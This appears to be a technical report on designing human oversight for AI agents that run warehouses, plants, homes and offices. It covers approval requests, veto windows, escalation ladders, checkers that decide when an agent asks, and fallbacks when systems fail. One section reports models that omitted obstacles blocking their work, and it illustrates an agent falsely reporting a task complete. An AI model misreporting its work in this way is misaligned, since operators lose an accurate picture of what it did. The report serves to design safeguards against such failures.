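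Osprey's *Add a Connector* adds that the master switch is off by default and that a laboratory can block every channel missing from its limits file. In the sample file, a motor can go anywhere from −100 to 100, but by no more than 2 at a time. The software can read critical settings back after writing them.

Asking the operator last saves her attention, because she never sees requests that the machine would reject anyway. The approval step can be set to always ask, never ask, or let the model decide whether to ask. An organisation that wants to guarantee that she is asked before the machine acts has to choose "always ask".

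### Approving a whole plan

Approving actions one at a time becomes impractical when a task contains dozens of them. One user at the Advanced Light Source asked an agent how the beam's size depends on the gap in the insertion devices, the arrays of magnets that make the electrons give off X-rays. Before calling any tool, the agent wrote a complete plan to find the right channels among more than 10,000, look up the range of gaps over the past three days, write a measurement script, run it and plot the results. In Osprey's planning mode, the operator can approve, edit or reject individual steps before the work starts.

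The run measured 30 gap settings in each direction, and one careful reading of the plan was probably a better check than about 60 separate approval prompts. Hellert and colleagues estimate that an expert would have needed several hours to prepare and carry out the measurement by hand.

However, that plan did not contain the actual gap values, because the agent had not looked them up yet. Plans often have this problem, which is why the Advanced Light Source also requires approval of the steps that move equipment. Osprey can also pause to show the operator the script, but a page of code is harder to judge than a single setpoint.

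People may also trust a plan too much. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent would do. In the warehouse, the software could hold the agent to the approved plan by checking each command against it and stopping at the first mismatch.

While Osprey waits for an answer, it saves the agent's state so that work can resume where it stopped. The equipment's condition can change during the wait, so a plan that an operator approves three hours later may be out of date. The software therefore needs fresh readings before it continues.

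### Standing permission within limits

With standing permission, a person decides once, in advance, what the agent may do, and the agent then acts freely within those limits. The industrial dry-air plant in *Narrow and Deep* works this way, with permitted settings, ranges and hourly limits. Several research groups use the plant every day, so a bad setpoint can spoil their experiments.

*Adaptive Control of Scientific Instruments with Nonstationary Responses through Multimodal Agents* (2026) reports results from a similar arrangement on four ion sources, devices that produce beams of charged particles. For example, a supervised agent could set the acceleration voltage between 5 and 45 kilovolts, but only in steps of 1 to 5 kilovolts. Even with the step limits, the agent did about as well as people. It produced a beam in 310 of 360 attempts (86.1%), compared with 1,421 of 1,695 (83.8%) when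 people did the tuning. The difference could be due to chance, and the agent did worse on one of the four sources.

*Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (Du, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes an accelerator at Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago, where most of the Osprey installation only reads data. When the agent is allowed to act, it mainly runs existing measurement routines. For instance, it chooses the configuration for a magnet scan but does not write the scan's logic. The accelerator has a few million channels and every experiment depends on it, so the laboratory can't confine a mistake to one instrument.

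Wang and colleagues point out that each click on "always allow" widens what the agent may do, and that nothing in the products narrows it again. An expiry date would help. For example, the warehouse agent's permission could lapse at the end of each season, so that a refrigeration engineer has to review the range before renewing it.

Who sets the limits also matters. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) took people through a simulated day of 18 agent actions, some of which went beyond what the agent should have done. One group answered prompts as the actions came up, and another set four standing rules beforehand. In the initial sample of 94 people, the rules group blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than the prompt group. Only 16 people were in the rules group, and the plausible range for the difference is about 10 to 40 points,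 but the whole range favours prompts. This suggests that the supplier of a home agent should set cautious limits that residents can tighten easily but loosen only with more effort.

### The veto window

In a veto window, the agent announces an action and carries it out after a stated delay unless someone cancels. If nobody responds, the action goes ahead, whereas an action that requires approval does not. The designer should therefore choose between the two by asking which of those outcomes would be worse.

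An agent can use a veto window when lowering the warehouse setpoint to −25 °C at noon. It can notify the manager at 11:30 and proceed unless the manager objects. If the manager is in a meeting and misses the notice, the worst result is a higher electricity bill. A veto window is not suitable for unlocking the front door, because a burglar could get in if the resident missed the message.

Many people will miss the notice of a planned action. At the response rates that Heinisch and colleagues measured, a five-minute veto window would leave almost half of the actions unsupervised. A longer window catches more mistakes but also delays every correct action.

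The software should start the countdown only when the phone confirms that the notice has arrived. Otherwise, if the network is down, the agent would treat silence from someone who never received the notice as permission.

### Correction afterwards

Some mistakes, such as heating an office too much, are easy to fix after they happen. *Office-in-the-Loop* (Sawada, Mizuno and colleagues, 2025) describes the field trial discussed earlier, which took place in a 322 m² office in Yokohama with seven heating and cooling units. Thirty people took part, with about 19 in the office on an average day.

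Between 8 a.m. and 6 p.m., the language model GPT-4 chose new setpoints for the seven units every two hours. It received room temperatures, weather, estimated electricity use and the results of its earlier choices. It also received the occupants' ratings, from −3 (cold) through 0 (comfortable) to +3 (hot). The software ran the model ten times and used the most frequent answer. In a second version, another model also described a map of the office that showed temperatures and where people were.

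| Control method | Energy use compared with baseline | Discomfort score compared with baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed 23 °C, automatic mode (baseline) | – | – |
| Language model | −47.9% | −26.4% |
| Language model with office map | −35.0% | −25.9% |

In one day's logs, people in one area corrected the model by reporting that they felt slightly cold (−1), and the model set the unit to 20 °C. When they later reported 0, it switched the unit off, and it left the unit off after a rating of 0.6.

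The arrangement failed when people sent no ratings, because without the map the model could switch off the heating in an area where they were sitting. The map showed that they were there, which may partly explain why that version saved less energy. An agent that learns from complaints therefore needs another way to detect whether anyone is present, especially if the person is a frail resident who never complains.

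The savings in the trial cannot be credited to the model alone, because human operators double-checked the temperature settings. The baseline held 23 °C all day, and a simple rule that switched off units in comfortable areas might have achieved much of the saving. Excluding a break in the middle, the trial covered only about five and a half weeks of one winter, divided among three control methods.

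### What an approval request must show

The person answering a request often has nothing else to go on. Suppose the compressor in the warehouse's vaccine room fails at 02:10, as in the earlier example, and the manager's phone wakes her at 02:17. A good request would contain the following, with illustrative figures:

| Part of the request | What the manager reads |
|---|---|
| Current readings and their age | Vaccine room 2.6 °C, rising 0.1 °C a minute, limit 8 °C. Fish store −22 °C, alarm at −18 °C. Both read at 02:16. |
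| Exact command | Start backup unit B2 in the vaccine room at 3 °C and stop compressor C3 in the fish store. |
| Predicted effect | If you approve now, the vaccine room peaks at about 3.5 °C. The fish store warms to about −20 °C by 04:15. |
| Alternative | Carry the vaccines to the spare refrigerator. Someone must be on site by 02:45. |
| Expiry time | You can approve this until 02:47. After that, you will get a new request with new readings. |
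| If nobody answers | Nothing starts. The deputy's phone rings at 02:32. The vaccine room reaches 8 °C at about 03:10. |

A poor request for the same action might read:

> The vaccine room is getting warm. I recommend rebalancing the cooling to protect your stock. Approve? Yes / No / Always allow

"Rebalancing" could mean any of a dozen commands, and the manager cannot tell from it that the fish store will lose a compressor. She also cannot tell whether she has five minutes or an hour to respond. If she assumes that the agent will act without her, she may go back to sleep. If she taps "Always allow" at two in the morning, she grants the agent a standing permission.

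A poor approval request lets the model describe its own action. In *The Verifiable Action Card*, Irshad, Mughees and colleagues (2026) recommend building the request from the actual command, checking the command again before it runs, and treating anything short of a clear yes as a refusal. The predicted effect shown in the request can come from the validator's simulation. Du and colleagues add that readings should be labelled with their source and time, and that an approval should cover only one specific change to one specific target. Under their rules, an agent may not reuse an earlier approval stored in its memory.

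The detail an approval request needs depends on who receives it. In Osprey's documentation, an operator asks the agent to raise the current in a magnet by 0.5 amperes, and the prompt is "Write 1.7 A to SR03C:COR:H1:CURRENT?" That is enough for someone who requested the change a few seconds ago. Anyone else would need to see the present value (1.2 amperes) and what the change will do to the beam.

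A series of small requests can hide a large change, so each request should also show what the agent has already done. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes a layout that groups earlier actions by their combined consequences instead of listing them by time. For the warehouse, this layout could show that this is the third increase tonight and that the setpoint is now 3 °C above where it started.

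### Approving by habit and trusting too much

Reviewers may answer carelessly even when a request is clear. In the simulated day of agent actions, the group that answered prompts throughout approved 96 of the 238 overreaching actions it saw, or 40%. This gives a catch rate, the share of wrong proposals that a reviewer notices and stops, of about 60%.

Catching 60% of harmful actions reduces their number by a factor of 2.5. Bridges's target for drilled plant operators would reduce it by a factor of ten, and an interlock at safety integrity level 2 must reduce it by more than a factor of 100. The comparison is rough because these figures come from very different tasks, but approval looks far too weak to be the only protection against a high-graded action.

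People often stop reviewing actions altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the agent's actions were approved automatically, sometimes because users wanted to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt did not explain what the command would do. One person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) admitted to often approving requests without much thought when in a rush.

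Other reviewers look carefully and still miss the error. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) followed 36 people as they supervised agents that wrote software. The participants ran tests and inspected the results, but did not run the one test that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about equally confident on every task, although they found defects much more often on some than on others. A reactor operator who checked everything except the cooling valve might feel as sure of her decision as if she had checked the valve too.

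Researchers have tested some remedies, with modest results:

- **A clearer display.** *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a screen that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not improve meaningfully. More confidence without more accuracy could make overtrust worse.
- **Watching live.** In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people watched agents use websites designed to manipulate them. The supervisors helped, often by stopping the task as soon as the agent did something unexpected. But the work was mentally tiring, and people who switched between the agent's written plan and its actions often missed actions.
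- **Asking less often.** *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models reviewers who tire with each request. In the model, an agent that asks about everything can be less safe than one that asks selectively, because the dangerous request arrives when the reviewer has stopped reading. Nobody tested this result on people in that work.

Asking less often still seems the best of these for physical equipment, since it has little downside where machine limits already exist. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) suggests that software first block forbidden actions, then approve low-risk ones automatically and send only the rest to a person. The warehouse manager might then get two requests a month instead of 20 a night. Almost all the studies behind this advice involved software or web tasks, and a trained operator responsible for a reactor may well review requests more carefully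 than a volunteer.

### Who may approve in a shared home

A plant's shift roster shows who is in charge, but a family has no such roster. If a home agent asks everyone in the home and acts on the first answer, a ten-year-old can approve unlocking the door. There seem to be no published trials of approval rules for shared homes, so what follows is mostly design judgement.

Any resident should be able to make things safer without asking the others. Whoever sees the leak message first should be able to close the water valve, and anyone who feels cold should be able to turn the heating up within the normal range. Actions that add risk need stricter rules. The household can name the adults who may approve unlocking the door, and each of them should confirm on their own phone. A shared speaker is a poor way to ask for approval, because a visitor, a child or someone outside an open window could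 answer.

If two named adults disagree about a risky action, the agent should hold off until they have talked. If the action is an urgent remedy, such as stopping a leak, one adult's approval should be enough even if the other objects, because waiting for them to agree would let the kitchen flood.

People at home should usually outrank people who are away, at least on heating. A resident at the office may approve a lower temperature to save money without knowing that her mother is sitting in the living room. When a change could harm a particular person, the agent should ask that person or a carer they have chosen.

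Averaging people's comfort ratings can hide discomfort. If one person rates the room −2 and another +2, the mean is 0, which looks comfortable. Sawada and colleagues avoided this when they scored comfort across the areas of the office by squaring the ratings, averaging them and taking the square root. For −2 and +2 the result is 2, which shows that both people are uncomfortable. The agent still can't use this score to decide whom to please, though in a bedroom it should probably be the person sleeping there.

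The list of approvers also has to change when the household does. A former partner who keeps an active account could unlock the door or turn off the heating from anywhere. Removing someone should take effect immediately and cancel any approvals they have given for later actions. All remaining adults should be able to see who approved what, because otherwise they may blame the agent for something one of them allowed.

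## Deciding when the agent should ask for help

An oversight system needs a way to decide which actions the agent should ask a person about. A warehouse manager who is asked about every action stops reading the requests, but an agent that never asks her can't use what she knows about the site.

### Act, ask, refuse or move to a safe state

*SAFETY SENTRY* (Chen, Hu and Wang, 2026) argues that a checker which labels actions only as safe or unsafe confuses whether an action is harmful in itself with whether it suits this user in this situation. The paper's checker has three possible outcomes: execute the action, ask the user, or refuse.

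An agent that controls physical equipment needs a fourth outcome, moving the equipment to a safe state, because the equipment keeps running when the agent refuses a command. If an agent refuses to cut a reactor's feed because it can't tell who sent the command, the reactor keeps heating up. The other three outcomes are enough for office software, where refusing to delete a file leaves the file in place.

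| Outcome | When it fits | Example in the warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| Act | The command is within the agent's limits, and its target and the current conditions are clear | Lower the air setpoint to −25 °C at noon |
| Ask | The action may be right, but that depends on something a person knows or has to decide | Start a backup unit that takes power from the fish store |
| Refuse | No answer would make the action acceptable | Raise an alarm limit to stop the alarm sounding |
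| Move to a safe state | The equipment can't stay as it is while somebody decides | Return to a fixed setpoint of −22 °C when the agent's air readings stop |

Before sending a question, the software should apply the response-time test to see whether the equipment can wait for the answer. If it can't, the software should put the equipment in the safe state, then ask what to do next. Engineers should choose that state, as the next section discusses.

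### When asking pays

Suppose the warehouse agent plans to skip tonight's defrost because the cooling coils look clean. If it is wrong, ice blocks the fans and a technician's visit costs €500. The agent is wrong 2% of the time, and the manager catches 90% of these errors when asked. Each request costs €3: €2.50 for four minutes of her time and €0.50 for the delay. These figures are illustrative.

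If the agent doesn't ask, the expected loss is 0.02 × €500 = €10. If it asks, only the errors she misses get through, so the expected loss falls to 0.02 × 0.1 × €500 = €1. Asking therefore saves €9 and costs €3. In general, asking pays when

error probability × catch rate × cost of a wrong action > cost of interruption + cost of delay

If the manager gets so many requests that her catch rate drops to 0.2, the saving falls to 0.02 × 0.2 × €500 = €2. That is less than the €3 cost of asking, so asking no longer pays. The break-even catch rate is 0.3. The catch rate in the simulated day of permission prompts was roughly 60%, which would give a saving of about €6.

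The rule leaves out the cost of good proposals that the manager rejects by mistake. If she rejects 5% of them, and skipping each defrost would have saved €20 of electricity, that adds about €1 to the cost of each request. This makes little difference at a catch rate of 0.9, but it further weakens the case for asking a poor reviewer.

It also leaves out the option of waiting. *Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of assistants that act on their own initiative, models a choice between staying silent, asking, offering help and acting. Staying silent has value because the agent can learn more and decide later. The warehouse agent can often take another coil reading ten minutes later with almost no effort, and that reading may answer the question.

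The same model gives a test for badly chosen questions. A question has no value as a source of information if no possible answer would change what the agent does next. A designer can write down what the agent would do after "yes", "no" and "I don't know", and delete the question if all three lead to the same action.

### Why severe harm needs a different rule

Suppose a command at the chemical plant has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a €1 million explosion, and a tired reviewer would catch 20% of such errors. The formula gives 0.00001 × 0.2 × €1,000,000 = €2. That is less than the €3 cost of asking, so the agent would go ahead without asking.

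The answer is absurd partly because the formula compares only asking and acting. When the harm is severe and the reviewer is unreliable, it is usually better to remove the agent's access to the command or to add a lower-level interlock that blocks the command when it is unsafe.

The inputs are also least reliable for rare disasters. To show with 95% confidence that an error rate is below 1 in 100,000, engineers would need about 300,000 trials without an error. Adding everything up in euros also means the owner's savings can outweigh an injury to an operator who gets none of the money.

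Tang and colleagues rule out any action that nobody has verifiably permitted, or whose chance of causing a severe loss exceeds a fixed maximum, however large its benefit. Only an explicit act of consent counts as permission, so a manager's approval of the last 30 requests doesn't authorise the next one.

Even that scheme needs a probability of severe loss, which is hard to estimate. For actions graded high on the action list, a simpler policy is to always ask, and to forbid the action if nobody can answer in time or judge it properly. The formula then applies only to actions graded low or medium, where a wrong estimate costs only money.

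### What should trigger a request

The formula requires the probability that this particular action is wrong, which can be very different from the agent's average error rate. Suppose the agent makes 1,000 decisions, of which 970 are routine and all correct. The other 30 are exceptions, such as a failed sensor or a missing part, and it gets 20 of them wrong. Its average error rate is 2%, but its error rate on the exceptions is 67%.

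A good trigger picks out the exceptions. If the agent asks about all 1,000 decisions, a reviewer with a catch rate of 0.9 saves €9,000 and the requests cost €3,000. Asking about only the 30 exceptions saves the same amount, but the requests cost €90. Even at a catch rate of 0.2, asking about the exceptions would save more than it costs, since each €3 request would save about €67 on average.

A model's stated confidence often can't identify the cases where the agent should ask for help. If the agent in this example reports that it is 98% sure every time, its confidence is accurate on average, but no threshold can separate the 30 exceptions from the rest. Confidence also depends on the readings the model receives, so a thermometer stuck at −22 °C can make the model sure that the fish are cold even when they aren't. Stated confidence doesn't measure how serious an error would be either, and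 a provider's update may change how often the model is right when it reports 98%.

Other triggers use evidence from outside the model:

| Trigger | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule by type of action | Every use of a listed command, whatever the model believes | Ordinary commands that are dangerous today, unless the rule includes the conditions |
| Stated confidence | Some cases that the model itself finds ambiguous | Confident errors and false readings |
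| Disagreement between sensors or models | A faulty sensor, or a decision on which two models differ | Faults and mistakes that both share |
| Unfamiliar conditions | Readings outside the range covered in testing | New combinations of individually normal readings |
| Repeated validator rejections | An agent that has misunderstood the plant or has no workable plan | Harmful actions that the validator accepts |

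Chen and colleagues object that fixed rules treat every action in a category alike, so that saving a scratch file raises the same alert as wiping a directory. This is a serious problem for an office agent with thousands of possible commands, but it matters less for a warehouse agent with 20, each with its own range and grade. Engineers can also test a fixed rule completely before they rely on it.

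Disagreement between sources is most useful as a signal to ask for help when the sources fail for different reasons. Two thermometers on the same iced-up wall may both be wrong, but comparing air temperature with compressor load would expose the problem. Comparing two language models is a weaker check because they may have learned the same mistakes from similar text.

Counting the validator's rejections takes almost no effort, but it could easily have missed all three trips in Alhazmi's simulated plant, because the validator had accepted the harmful actions.

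For most equipment, fixed rules are the best starting point for deciding when the agent should ask for help. To catch cases the rules miss, the agent should also ask when sensors disagree or conditions are unfamiliar. Low confidence can be another reason to ask, but the agent should never skip a request that these criteria call for because its confidence is high.

The trigger can be a small model. In *Do Proactive Agents Need an LLM to Decide When to Act?*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a network with 1.16 million parameters to decide when a desktop assistant should offer help. It took 11 milliseconds per event and ranked the moments that called for help better than any language-model trigger in the comparison. Offering help with computer work differs from asking for help with a compressor, but the result is a reason to try a small, fast program before having a language model monitor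 every reading.

### Safety Sentry's design and results

Chen and colleagues' checker, Safety Sentry, is a language model with 4 billion parameters. Its input is each proposed action, together with the task, the earlier steps and any notes on the user's preferences. It then generates an outcome, a reason and, if the outcome is to ask, the question.

About half of its 9,203 training and test records came from agents working in real office programs filled with invented data, including systems for patient records, passwords and team chat. The rest came from public benchmarks. Two language models labelled each action using a list of 14 patterns. The researchers settled the models' disagreements and checked the whole test set.

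Five of the patterns call for a question, and all five have close equivalents in the warehouse:

- **A missing value.** Someone tells the agent to cool a room but gives no temperature.
- **Unclear authority.** A contractor writes that the manager has already agreed to a change.
- **One irreversible action with a large effect.** The agent is about to release a pallet of fish for disposal.
- **An ambiguous target.** The instruction mentions "compressor 2", and two buildings have one.
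- **An unchecked state.** The agent wants to restart a fan because the repair should be finished by now.

The test set had 1,436 actions. The general-purpose models received instructions but no special training.

| Model | Right outcome | Acted when it should have asked | Asked when it should have acted | Refused when it should have refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Sentry | 91% | 5% | 5% | 93% |
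| Claude Opus 4.7 | 73% | 15% | 14% | 82% |
| GPT-5.5 | 70% | 27% | 8% | 52% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 60% | 58% | 4% | 61% |
| Qwen3.5-4B (Safety Sentry before training) | 52% | 47% | 23% | 56% |

DeepSeek-V3 rarely asked the user unnecessary questions, but it went ahead with more than half of the actions it should have asked about. A designer who measured only unnecessary questions would have chosen it over every other model in the table.

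Safety Sentry had an advantage in this comparison because it had trained on the same kind of labels that the test used. On an email system it had not trained on, it still chose the right outcome in 85% of cases, against 81% for Claude Opus 4.7, but it asked needlessly about 16% of the actions it should have carried out. The 5% figure for missed questions may also be unreliable, because a second training run of the same design missed 16%, although a different threshold could explain part of that gap.

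A threshold controls how readily Safety Sentry asks for help. It applies only to actions the model does not refuse, so changing it cannot permit a refused action. For each remaining action, the software divides the model's probability for "execute" by the sum of its probabilities for "execute" and "ask". In the main results, the action goes ahead only if this share is at least 68%. The threshold that best balanced the two kinds of error was 78% for the password system and 38% for a ticketing system. The share is also a form of confidence, but it comes from a model trained on labelled examples of this one decision.

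The general models had trouble using notes about the user. Chen and colleagues tested actions where such a note changed the correct decision, such as a note that the user wants to confirm anything irreversible. Adding the note lowered Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy from 72.5% to 56.5%, but Safety Sentry's only from 88% to 87%. In a separate test with contradictory or outdated notes, Safety Sentry's accuracy fell to 81%. A home agent that relies on a note about a frail grandmother could fail in the same way, so the minimum temperature should be set in fixed code.

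The list of patterns applies to equipment better than the error rates do. In the office tests, little changed while the checker ran, no sensor drifted, and the correct labels were based on judgements about text rather than measured injury or loss. An equipment owner would need labelled cases from a similar site, especially exceptions. The checker's delay of about 1.6 seconds per action would be harmless in a cold store.

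### Limiting the number of questions

A checker like this treats each action separately, so it can still send the manager 20 reasonable questions in one night. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) tested a cap on questions, called an interruption budget. Eight language models handled 382 customer-service and shopping tasks. Another language model played the customer and revealed preferences only when asked.

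The study also scored how much attention each question demanded. A question scores one point, plus up to one more if it is hard to read and up to one more if it was not worth asking. For example, a clear and necessary question might score 1.2, while a confusing one about something the agent could have looked up might score 2.5. Two people compared conversations with equal numbers of questions. Excluding ties, they found the conversation with the higher score more tiring in 75% of their judgements.

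| Questions allowed per task | Reduction in attention cost | Share of asking's benefit kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 49% |
| 2 | 52% | 71% |
| 3 | 36% | 80% |

Zhang and colleagues also report that agents with a limit on questions kept 86% to 94% of their total task score. These percentages understate the effect of the limit, because agents that never asked anything already earned much of the score. A limit of one question removed half of the gain from asking.

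Telling the models to ask sparingly reduced the demand on the user's attention by only 16%. Adding a review step was more effective. It compared each proposed question with a memory of the task, including a word-for-word record of the user's earlier answers. Under the same budget, this reduced the demand by another 13% with little loss in score, mostly by dropping low-value questions. Without the memory, the review made results slightly worse for the same demand on attention. The warehouse agent should likewise keep the manager's answers, so that it doesn't repeat questions about the four o'clock truck.

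Some models were much better at asking for help than others. On telecom support tasks with no cap on questions, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions per task and gained 5.5 points over not asking, while GPT-6 Astra asked 1.6 and gained 31.9. A strong model probably needs a looser cap, since each of its questions helps more.

The cap on questions does not transfer directly to equipment. In the study, an agent that had reached its cap carried on without an answer, which at worst meant a shopper got the wrong milk. If the warehouse agent has used its three questions by noon and a compressor fails at two, it must still be able to reach the manager. Zhang and colleagues exempted confirmations that the service's own rules required, and that exemption is worth copying. The cap should cover only optional questions, such as whether to try a cheaper schedule. Once the agent reaches the cap, it should leave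 the setting alone.

The simulated customers also answered every question immediately, at any hour. Real people would have been slower, so the study probably understates the delay a question causes on a night shift.

### Obstacles the agent does not report

If an escalation system relies on the agent to report its own problems, operators won't learn of the ones it leaves out. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that the two new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, the company's coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, suspects that alignment got worse despite the similar scores on the other tests, because he expects tests to become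 more misleading as models improve.

The tests involved digital work, so they do not show how often an agent would hide a stuck valve. But if an agent tries to pre-cool two rooms, gets no response from the second compressor and still reports that pre-cooling is complete, the manager has no reason to look further until one of the rooms warms up.

The software around the model can prevent failures from going unreported more reliably than instructions to the model can. It already has a record of failed commands, missing readings and proposals the validator rejected. It should attach that list to every report and request human help itself when an important command has failed. The model can explain the problem in plain language, but it should not be able to edit the list.

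### The escalation ladder

The first person asked for help may be asleep, so the agent also needs an escalation ladder that sets out who gets the request, how long each person has to respond, and what happens if nobody does.

The deadlines should be calculated by working back from when harm would occur. In the vaccine room from the earlier example, the air reaches 8 °C at 03:10 and the backup unit needs eight minutes to take effect, so it must start by 03:02. With a seven-minute margin, the deadline for acting is 02:55. The whole example, including these times, is illustrative.

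| Time | Who gets the request | What they can do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 02:17 | Manager on call | Approve or reject the backup unit | 02:32 |
| 02:32 | Deputy, with new readings, while the manager can still answer | The same | 02:42 |
| 02:42 | Night guard at the warehouse | Start carrying the vaccines to the spare refrigerator | 02:45 |
| 02:55 | Nobody | The software starts the backup unit if nobody has answered and the fish store is below −21 °C | – |

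The last row changes the earlier design, in which nothing started without an answer. Under that design, if everyone slept through the request, the vaccines would spoil while a working backup unit stood idle. Under the new default, the vaccine room peaks at about 7.3 °C and the fish warm by a degree or two. The owner can compare those outcomes in advance and authorise the default. Asking first is still worthwhile because the manager may know that the backup unit is unsafe to run. The agent also has to tell her about the default when it asks, so that she doesn't assume silence means no.

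Sending a request to more people helps only if they don't all miss it for the same reason. If each of three people independently has a 70% chance of answering in time, the chance that none of them does is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7%. A phone-network failure would cut off all three at once, so at least one escalation step should use another channel, such as a siren in the guard's office.

The agent should pass a request to the next person only when nobody already asked has replied. If the manager rejects the backup unit at 02:20, the agent must not ask the deputy the same question. The first person to accept the request should take charge, and everyone else should see who that is, because two people giving commands to the same compressors can make things worse.

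Somebody who joins at 02:42 also needs more than the original request contained. The handover should show:

- what the agent has already tried, including commands that failed;
- who has had the request and what they answered;
- which commands are still running or waiting to run;
- who or what is controlling the equipment now.

A house can use a shorter escalation ladder. If the heating fails on a freezing night, the agent can call the resident, then another named adult, then a neighbour with a key, while the frost-protection rule keeps working without any of them. The reactor that loses cooling has only seven minutes, which is too little time to try one person after another. A slower problem at the plant, such as deposits building up in the cooling jacket, could go to the operator, then the shift supervisor, then a process engineer in the morning, with the reactor back at 80 °C in the meantime.

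### How many requests one operator can handle

Escalation ladders often end at a monitoring centre that covers many sites. Suppose one operator there is responsible for 40 warehouses, each warehouse sends three requests a day, and each request takes four minutes to answer. The operator would then have 120 requests a day, which take 480 minutes to answer. Spread evenly over 24 hours, that is five requests and 20 minutes of work an hour. If the centre were staffed for only one eight-hour shift, the requests would fill the whole shift.

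Requests that take up only twenty minutes an hour can still overlap, because they do not arrive at even intervals. The table assumes that they arrive at random and that each takes exactly four minutes.

| Requests per hour | Work per hour | Average wait before the operator starts on a request |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 min | 1 min |
| 10 | 40 min | 4 min |
| 12 | 48 min | 8 min |
| 14 | 56 min | 28 min |
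| 50 | 200 min | Keeps growing |

The time a request waits for the operator rises steeply well before the operator is fully occupied, and this wait counts towards the response time. A monitoring centre should therefore plan for requests to take up perhaps half of the operator's hour.

The last row shows a storm that multiplies the load by ten. One operator can answer at most 15 requests an hour, so the backlog grows by 35 an hour and reaches 140 after four hours. Even if the load then returns to normal, the operator can reduce the backlog by only ten requests an hour and needs 14 hours to clear it.

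Control rooms have long had limits on how often alarms should interrupt an operator, a problem similar to deciding how often an agent should ask for help. EEMUA 191, a British guide to alarm systems, and the American standard ISA-18.2 both list an average of about one alarm every ten minutes per operator, or roughly 150 a day, as very likely acceptable. The most an operator can manage, according to ISA-18.2, is about two every ten minutes. More than ten in ten minutes counts as an alarm flood.

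By those figures, five requests an hour is only just acceptable. The 120 daily requests use up four-fifths of the allowance and leave room for 30 ordinary alarms from all 40 sites together. In the storm, the operator gets about eight requests every ten minutes, which is four times the manageable rate but still below the threshold for a flood. A centre that watched only for floods would not notice the operator falling further behind. Alarm limits are based on the number of alarms, many of which take seconds to deal with, so a centre that handles approval requests should also measure the operator's workload in minutes.

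The storm affects every part of the formula for when the agent should ask for help. Errors become more likely because conditions are unusual, which makes asking more valuable. But the queue increases the harm from delay, and a hurried operator catches fewer mistakes, so sending more requests is the wrong response.

Grouping requests helps most. Suppose 36 of the 50 hourly requests come from one regional power cut. The operator can put all the affected warehouses on a prepared storm setting with a single decision, which leaves 15 requests an hour, counting that decision. If the software also postpones five optional requests, ten remain, and the average wait falls to about four minutes. The software should sort those ten by time to harm, so that a warming vaccine room comes before a frozen-fish store with a day to spare. If a request can't reach the front of the queue before its deadline, the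 software should apply that request's default straight away, while the default can still work.

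## Keeping equipment safe when the agent, a sensor or the network fails

Approval requests and escalation ladders depend on a running model, a working network and correct readings. All of these fail sometimes, and during a failure the fish in a cold store still need cooling and a chemical reaction still gives off heat. The designer therefore has to choose a fallback for each failure in advance, so that the equipment behaves predictably when the agent can't control it.

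### Eight failures and how to detect them

| Failure | Sign | Detector | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model service unavailable | Requests time out or return errors | The software that calls the model | Standard setpoints under local control |
| Agent stalled or looping | No finished decision, or the same tool call over and over | Watchdog timer and a cap on calls | Stop the agent, cancel its waiting commands, use standard setpoints |
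| Network cut | Messages stop arriving | Watchdog timer in the equipment's own controller | Local control that needs no outside messages |
| Sensor wrong | A reading freezes, jumps or disagrees with another | A program that compares different kinds of sensor | A trusted second sensor, and no optional changes |
| Command lost or repeated | No confirmation, or the same command number twice | The agent's software for losses, the device for repeats | Resend a lost command if it is still valid, ignore a repeat |
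| Actuator stuck | The device acknowledges a command, but flow, current or temperature doesn't change | An independent sensor | A second device that does the same job, or a shutdown of whatever feeds the problem |
| Power out | The mains voltage disappears | A controller with a battery | Backup power for the most urgent loads, then a staged restart |
| Supervisor unreachable | No reply, or no sign that the message arrived | The escalation software | The default that the owner authorised beforehand |

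The detector has to run outside the part that might fail, because a stalled agent can't report that it has stalled.

The software also can't rely on error messages. In August 2026, a fault in Google's service stopped Google Home devices from responding to voice commands overnight. Schenck (2026), in *Google Home devices should now be up and running again*, reported that the devices failed silently. A resident who asks for the lights to go off can see that they are still on, but nobody is there to notice if the same service fails to start the heating in an empty house. The software therefore has to treat a missing reading or an unfinished command as a fault.

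### Watchdog timers

A watchdog timer counts down and triggers a fallback if it reaches zero. Every message from the agent resets it. If the messages stop, the equipment's own controller takes over, whether the fault is in the model, the agent or the network.

Building engineers used these timers long before language models. Johnson Controls' *Network occupancy override timeout* (2024) describes one for heating and cooling equipment. If the building's central system sends no occupancy signal for 15 minutes, the equipment goes back to treating the building as occupied. This wastes some energy if the building is empty, but treating it as unoccupied could leave people in a cold or stuffy room.

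Similar timers exist for homes. The home energy controller described in evcc's *Awatt Electronic HEMS PRO (EEBus)* limits large appliances to 4.2 kW by default if it loses the regular signal from the control box that normally sets the limit. In Home Assistant, open-source home-automation software that runs in millions of homes, *Set failsafe* lets a resident set a timeout and a fallback setting for one make of car charger.

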